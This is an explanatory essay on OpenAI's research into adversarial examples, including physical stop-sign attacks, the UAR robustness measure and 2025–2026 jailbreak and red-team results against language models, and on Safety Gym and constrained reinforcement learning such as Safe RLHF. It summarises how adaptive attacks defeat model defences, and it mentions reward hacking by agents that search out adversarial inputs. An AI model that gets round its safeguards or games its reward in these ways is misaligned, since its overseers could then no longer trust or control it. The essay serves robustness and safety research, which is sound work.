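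OpenAI gave two reasons why adversarial examples are hard to defend against. First, making one means solving an optimisation problem that mathematicians cannot yet describe well for neural networks, so it is hard to prove that a defence rules such examples out. Second, a defended model has to handle every possible input, because an attacker can choose any of them, while in normal use it meets only a tiny fraction. Even for greyscale pictures of 84 by 84 pixels, the number of possible inputs has about 17,000 digits.

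Every defence OpenAI had tested blocked one kind of attack but left another open to an attacker who knew about the defence. OpenAI therefore asked researchers for defences that could withstand a powerful attacker who adapts to them.

### The stop sign and the moving car

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that a car approaches a sign from changing distances and angles, whereas an adversarial pattern works only from a narrow range of them. They printed altered stop signs and photographed them. With one type of alteration, an object detector found the altered signs 45% as often as unaltered ones from 0.5 metres, and 96% as often from 1.5 metres.

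The evidence was weaker than the title suggested. At 1.5 metres, the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, and one attack on a separate sign classifier worked better from farther away. But Lu and colleagues were right to ask whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they expected adversarial examples to become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

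OpenAI replied within days with *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), in which Anish Athalye agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. A classifier mistook an altered picture of a cat for a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right answer. Athalye then found a single alteration that fooled the classifier across many random sizes, rotations, shifts and amounts of noise. He and Ilya Sutskever gave the details in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017).

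This result refuted the idea that a changing viewpoint alone is a defence. The attack targeted an image classifier, so it did not show that someone could fool a car, whose object detector first has to find the sign in the street scene.

Other researchers closed much of that gap within the year. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reported that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving vehicle. In December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the researchers who had earlier seen no need to worry, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They fooled two standard detectors, and some of their examples worked as physical objects, although the alterations had to be large. Yan and Yin (2025) still described the risk to automated driving as huge in their review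 *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*.

### Measuring robustness to an unexpected attack

Most defences of the period protected against one familiar kind of alteration, usually a small change to every pixel, but real attackers can use other kinds. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries*, published in August 2019, introduced a measure of robustness to unfamiliar alterations. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) described the method in a paper of the same name.

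The measure is called UAR, for unforeseen attack robustness. Researchers attack a model with a kind of alteration it was not trained on, such as simulated fog or snow. They measure its accuracy at several strengths of attack and average the results. Then they divide by the average accuracy of models trained specifically against that attack, and multiply by 100. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 60%, 30% and 0% as the fog thickens, while models trained on fog score 80%, 60% and 40%. The averages are 30% and 60%, so the UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as models trained against that attack.

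Adversarially trained models often scored poorly on unfamiliar attacks. In one case, OpenAI trained models to resist increasingly large changes to individual pixels. At first this also helped against attacks that limit the total change across the picture rather than the change to each pixel. Beyond a certain point, further training reduced protection against this second kind of attack and didn't improve protection against the first. A developer who tested only the first kind would have missed the reduction.

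OpenAI also found that testing too narrow a range of attack strengths could reverse the conclusion about which model was more robust. One limit of UAR is that it compares models with adversarially trained ones, and adversarial training is an imperfect defence. If models trained on fog classify only 20% of foggy pictures correctly, a model can score 100 and still misclassify most of them.

### Is a security problem a safety problem?

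Goodfellow, Papernot and their co-authors acknowledged in the 2017 post that AI safety usually brings to mind much harder questions, such as how designers can get agents far more intelligent than people to behave as intended. They argued that adversarial examples "give us some traction" on AI safety because even simple present-day models behave in ways nobody intended. They also argued that the problem was concrete, that researchers could work on it straight away, and that it was hard enough to need serious effort.

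One could object that OpenAI had simply relabeled as safety a security topic that its staff already worked on. The 2016 paper was about accidents, not deliberate attacks, and Amodei and colleagues had set security aside as a separate problem. Two months before the OpenAI post, Papernot and Goodfellow had introduced the same subject in *Breaking things is easy* (2016) as "the security and privacy of machine learning", without presenting it as AI safety.

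OpenAI argued that adversarial examples are a safety problem because they show that algorithms can behave differently from what their designers intend. They do show this, but by the same reasoning every software bug would be a safety problem. A better test is whether progress in defending against attackers would also help when there is no attacker.

The evidence gives little reason to think that work on adversarial examples helps prevent ordinary accidents. In the linear example, random changes moved the output about thirty times less than the worst-case change did, and ordinary disturbances are not usually the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues tried training models on random noise instead of adversarial examples. Those models still got 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits wrong, about as many as a model with no special training. So a model can cope with random disturbances and still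 be highly vulnerable to attack. The speech recognisers that failed on accented speech in 2016, a case of distributional shift, needed broader training data more than protection from an attacker.

The case is much stronger when the system itself does the searching. An agent trained on a learned reward, as in OpenAI's work of June 2017, searches for inputs that score highly, much as an attacker would. Some of the inputs it finds may be adversarial examples, and the result is reward hacking without any malicious person involved. Amodei and colleagues saw this risk but noted that resistance to adversarial examples would address only some kinds of reward hacking. It would not have helped with the boat, because the boat's score was a simple count.

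*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, is compatible with both views. Its reasons for studying the subject include protecting against attackers, testing how a model does in the worst case, and measuring progress in machine learning beyond average performance. Worst-case testing is the most relevant to AI safety. It matters most where one mistake would do great harm, or where something is searching for mistakes. OpenAI's post hinted at this by mentioning highly intelligent agents, but it gave no argument that a defence for image classifiers would also work for them.

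### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's diagnosis held up well. In *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow had hoped for more effective defences by December 2017. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), seven of nine defences at a leading conference in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients, the same trick of hiding the errors, and researchers got round all seven. Another team examined 13 defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke every one.

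OpenAI was too pessimistic about adversarial training, which it suspected of mostly hiding the gradient. Adversarial training is the practical defence that has lasted, though it scales poorly to large models, does not protect against kinds of attack not used in training, and somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some newer defences have mathematical proofs, which partly addresses the complaint about missing theory, but the proofs typically cover only changes smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

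OpenAI called the problem "far from solved" in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). It quoted Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in breaking defences, as saying "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere."

Language models have made the problem harder to define and measure. With images, researchers could limit the change to each pixel and count wrong labels. An attacker can write anything to a language model, and tries to make it produce harmful text or take harmful actions. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, that researchers often rely on another language model to judge it, and that companies update their models without notice, so others cannot repeat the test. They also note that people still found worse failures than automated search did, unlike with images. A defender therefore cannot rely on automated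 search to show how bad the worst case is.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defences for language models, and none withstood a strong attacker who tailored the attack to it. Human testers succeeded in every scenario, including those where a fixed set of attacks had failed completely. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes existing defences as reactive and built for known classes of attack, which is close to what OpenAI wrote in 2017.

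In 2025 experiments, OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason before answering. The success rate of attacks often fell, in many cases almost to zero. Because the models had no information about the type of attack, extra reasoning might also help against unforeseen attacks, where UAR had revealed a weakness in 2019. It did not help in every case, particularly with requests that are acceptable in some contexts but not in others. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2026) adds that the benefit fades when attackers can use the model's gradients or supply images, though it argues that reasoning can still help in those cases.

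The strongest commercial models now resist most attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), about 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded much more often. Overall success rates were 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1. The rate rose partly because Fable 5.1 responded to more adversarial prompts, 76.4% of a matched set compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. A developer relying on the Fable 5 result would have missed this change. The study recommends testing each new version again and breaking down the results by type of harm.

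## Safety Gym (November 2019): measuring whether agents learn safely

A reinforcement-learning agent makes mistakes even without an attacker, because it has to try actions to find out which ones work. This is why safe exploration was one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. They noted that engineers often manage with hard-coded rules, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For other cases, Amodei and colleagues wanted more general methods and a suite of test environments to help develop them.

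OpenAI released Safety Gym, a suite in this spirit, on 21 November 2019. In the post announcing it, *Safety Gym* (2019), Joshua Achiam, Alex Ray and Dario Amodei gave the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At first, the arm might flail at random and hit someone. A barrier would protect people from one arm, but simple physical measures won't always be possible for systems that work in a wider range of conditions. Most agents at the time trained in simulators, where accidents hurt nobody. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected more training to move into the real world because interactions between people and machines are hard to simulate.

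### Setting a limit instead of a fine

Ray and colleagues proposed that the field standardise on constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping one or more separately measured costs below set limits. The reward r covers the task and the cost c covers unsafe behaviour. With a single cost, training looks for the policy that will

maximise the expected total of r, subject to: expected total of c ≤ d.

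"Expected" means averaged over many episodes (runs of the task), and d is a limit the designer chooses. The mathematical framework was already standard. Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to agree on it so that they could compare their methods.

The simpler alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. OpenAI explained the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In an example with invented numbers, each trip pays 10, reckless driving makes 12 trips and 2 collisions an hour, and careful driving makes 8 trips and 0.1 collisions. With a fine of F, reckless driving earns 120 − 2F an hour and careful driving earns 80 − 0.1F. The two are equal when F is about 21, so reckless driving earns more with any smaller fine. If the pay per trip doubles, the threshold doubles to about 42, and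 a fine of 30, which was high enough before, is now too low. The designer can't calculate the right fine without knowing in advance how the car might drive.

In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, say 0.5 an hour, and the training procedure finds the fine. A common way to do this is the Lagrangian method, in which the agent maximises

total reward − λ × (total cost − d).

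The fine is a number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the cost is under the limit. Suppose λ changes each round by twice the difference between the collision rate and the limit. The reckless car's rate is 1.5 above the limit, so the fine rises by 3 a round. After eight rounds it reaches 24, and careful driving scores higher than reckless driving.

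The example also shows a weakness of the method. The careful car is 0.4 below the limit, so the fine now falls by 0.8 a round. Four rounds later the fine is 20.8, and reckless driving is the better choice again. The car keeps switching between the two styles, and over time it averages 0.5 collisions an hour. Real agents change their behaviour more gradually, but their costs also tend to swing above and below the limit during training.

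Later work mostly supports the complaint about fixed penalties. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn from images, tried four sizes of penalty and found that the balance between reward and cost depended heavily on the size chosen. On one task, however, a fixed penalty earned the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit. Finding a penalty that works well takes a lot of trial and error.

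### Robots, vases and gremlins

Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point moves on a flat plane and can turn, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The three tasks are reaching a goal, pressing the highlighted button, and pushing a box to a goal. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has one version without constraints and two with constraints and increasingly dense clutter, which makes 9 unconstrained environments and 18 constrained ones.

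The clutter consists of hazardous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the cost is 1 for each time step when the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe route.

The vases recall the side-effects experiment proposed in 2016, but this test is much easier because the designer lists what counts as unsafe. The list can still have gaps. For example, each of the easier goal environments contains a vase, but hitting it doesn't count as unsafe. The robots also don't have to work out from a picture which things are dangerous, because each of their simulated range sensors detects only one kind of object.

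Ray and colleagues recommended three measurements. The first two are the agent's average reward and average cost per episode at the end of training. The third is the cost rate, the average cost per step over the whole of training, which comes closest to measuring safe exploration. An agent that breaks the cost limit ranks below every agent that keeps to it, however much reward it earns. The researchers acknowledged that the cost rate can hide instability, since an agent that swings between safe and dangerous behaviour can have the same average as a steady one.

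### Keeping the limit cost most of the reward

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms as baselines. Four were PPO and TRPO, which are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that ignore the cost, and a Lagrangian version of each. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), solves a small constrained problem at every update and is designed to keep the agent within the limit throughout training. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode. The researchers trained each algorithm three times in each environment, with different random seeds.

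The table gives averages over the 18 constrained environments, as percentages of PPO's results. Excess cost is the cost above the limit at the end of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO | 109.4% | 113.2% | 100.4% |
| CPO | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |

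The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the cost limit but lost two thirds or more of the reward. CPO retained most of the reward, along with more than half of the excess cost. This contradicted a 2017 paper, with Achiam as lead author, in which CPO had done better. The researchers attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors that mattered more in these harder environments.

The comparison was not quite fair to CPO. Ray and colleagues left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 version had used, and they cautioned that their hand-tuned settings might not show any algorithm at its best. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), Ji, Zhang and colleagues compared OpenAI's CPO code with their own on four navigation tasks. CPO's costs were about 2 to 3.7 times the limit with OpenAI's code and 1.1 to 1.8 times the limit with theirs, so the implementation explains only part of the failure.

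Doggo learned to walk and earned high rewards without constraints, but did poorly with them. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.0% of PPO's reward, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5% of it. Both algorithms did much better with Point, which doesn't have to learn to walk, so the difficulty lay in learning to walk and avoid things at the same time.

None of these methods came near the post's ideal of a car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a run that averaged 25 unsafe steps per episode throughout would include 250,000 of them. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard methods of this kind "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them", and thought agents with a memory of past events or a model of their surroundings might do better.

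### Who writes the cost function?

The main objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that designers still have to specify the costs. If they can't write a reward function that captures what they want, they may do no better with a cost function. For example, a limit on collisions might have made the boat that never finished its race circle the lagoon more carefully, but it would not have made the boat head for the finish line.

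Ray and colleagues raised this objection and gave two replies. First, designers don't have to write the costs by hand, since methods that learn a reward from people's choices can learn a cost in the same way. Second, separating "do" from "don't" should make safety rules easier to learn and reuse. An agent rewarded for assembling one product learns little about assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the agent is building. They presented the second reply as a conjecture, and Safety Gym tested neither reply, because every environment came with its costs already defined.

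*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provided a test of the first reply in language models. The team asked people to compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements, then used the Lagrangian method to maximise helpfulness while limiting harm. People agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

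After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to the limit, because from the second round the team also added new questions that had provoked harmful answers. Dai and colleagues tested the method better by comparing it with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. The very small and very large penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did less well than the adjustable penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge.

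This is good evidence that a model can learn a usable cost from people. But the learned cost is a proxy, and the final cost model was wrong about whether an answer was safe about 14% of the time. Dai and colleagues also wanted every answer to be safe, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead. Very harmless answers can therefore offset a harmful one.

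Researchers have since tried to fix this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to provide one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

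### The benchmark's successors

OpenAI did not maintain Safety Gym for long. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the code as archived, with no updates expected. The software that connected Safety Gym to its physics simulator also had no support after 2021. Ji and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, built Safety-Gymnasium as a replacement, with more robots and tasks, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

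Results for Doggo had improved somewhat by then. On the easier pushing task, the best method that kept to the limit earned 53% of unconstrained PPO's reward, and on the easier goal task the best earned 30%. On the button task, no method that kept to the limit earned more than 2%. CPO did best on the goal task, so the 2019 ranking does not hold everywhere.

The swings in cost also led to a new method. In the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) described how the limits of CPO on Safety Gym had prompted work on PID Lagrangian methods, which borrow from the controllers that engineers use to hold a machine at a set speed or temperature. The penalty depends on how far the cost is over the limit now, how fast it is changing, and how much excess has built up. In the car example, such a penalty would react sooner when collisions began to rise. Ji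 and colleagues found that a method of this type spent less of its training far above the limit.

The newest benchmark in this line, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), runs the simulation on graphics chips, which makes training up to 200 times faster. None of the seven constrained or penalised methods tested was best across all tasks. Learning to act safely from images remained largely unsolved, which suggests that Safety Gym's sensors had removed a hard part of the problem. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. The uncertainty shrank quickly up to five runs, and they used ten. OpenAI's three runs are too few to separate close results, such as those of the two Lagrangian methods, but the gap between those methods and CPO is large.

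Researchers still use the original tasks. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, published in November 2026, tests a new method on goal tasks with Point, Car, Doggo and a racing car, and reports low rates of constraint violation on all four.

CRAX also kept OpenAI's limit of 25, which Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) consider a mistake in *SB-TRPO*. They argue that a positive limit makes sense for wear and tear or battery use, but that no number of catastrophes is acceptable. They aim for zero cost instead, and report high safety with good task performance on Safety-Gymnasium. The objection is strong, because Ray and colleagues had themselves introduced safe exploration as a problem about unacceptable errors. But Wagner and colleagues leave safe exploration out of their work, considering only the finished agent and assuming that training takes place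 somewhere accidents do no harm.

### Could a benchmark certify a system?

OpenAI hoped that developers would eventually measure the safety of their systems as routinely as they measured accuracy. It suggested that governments might use such measures to create safety standards, and referred to comments it had sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ray and colleagues noted that in established engineering fields such as aerospace, making a system safe means identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them, which is naturally expressed as constraints and limits.

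Achiam's thesis more cautiously describes Safety Gym as useful for checking whether a learning procedure works, but not for evaluating a system meant for deployment, because its hazards are crude versions of those in robotics and do not represent the dangers in other fields. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers look for hazards throughout a system's life and hold safety reviews before major decisions. They also treat safety as a property of the whole system, since parts that work correctly can still interact in harmful ways. Achiam thought that most AI safety researchers did not know these practices, and that explicit constraints had only partly closed the gap. The thesis points out that even the best constrained algorithm would not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone had first assembled correct medical data and a way to test the answers.
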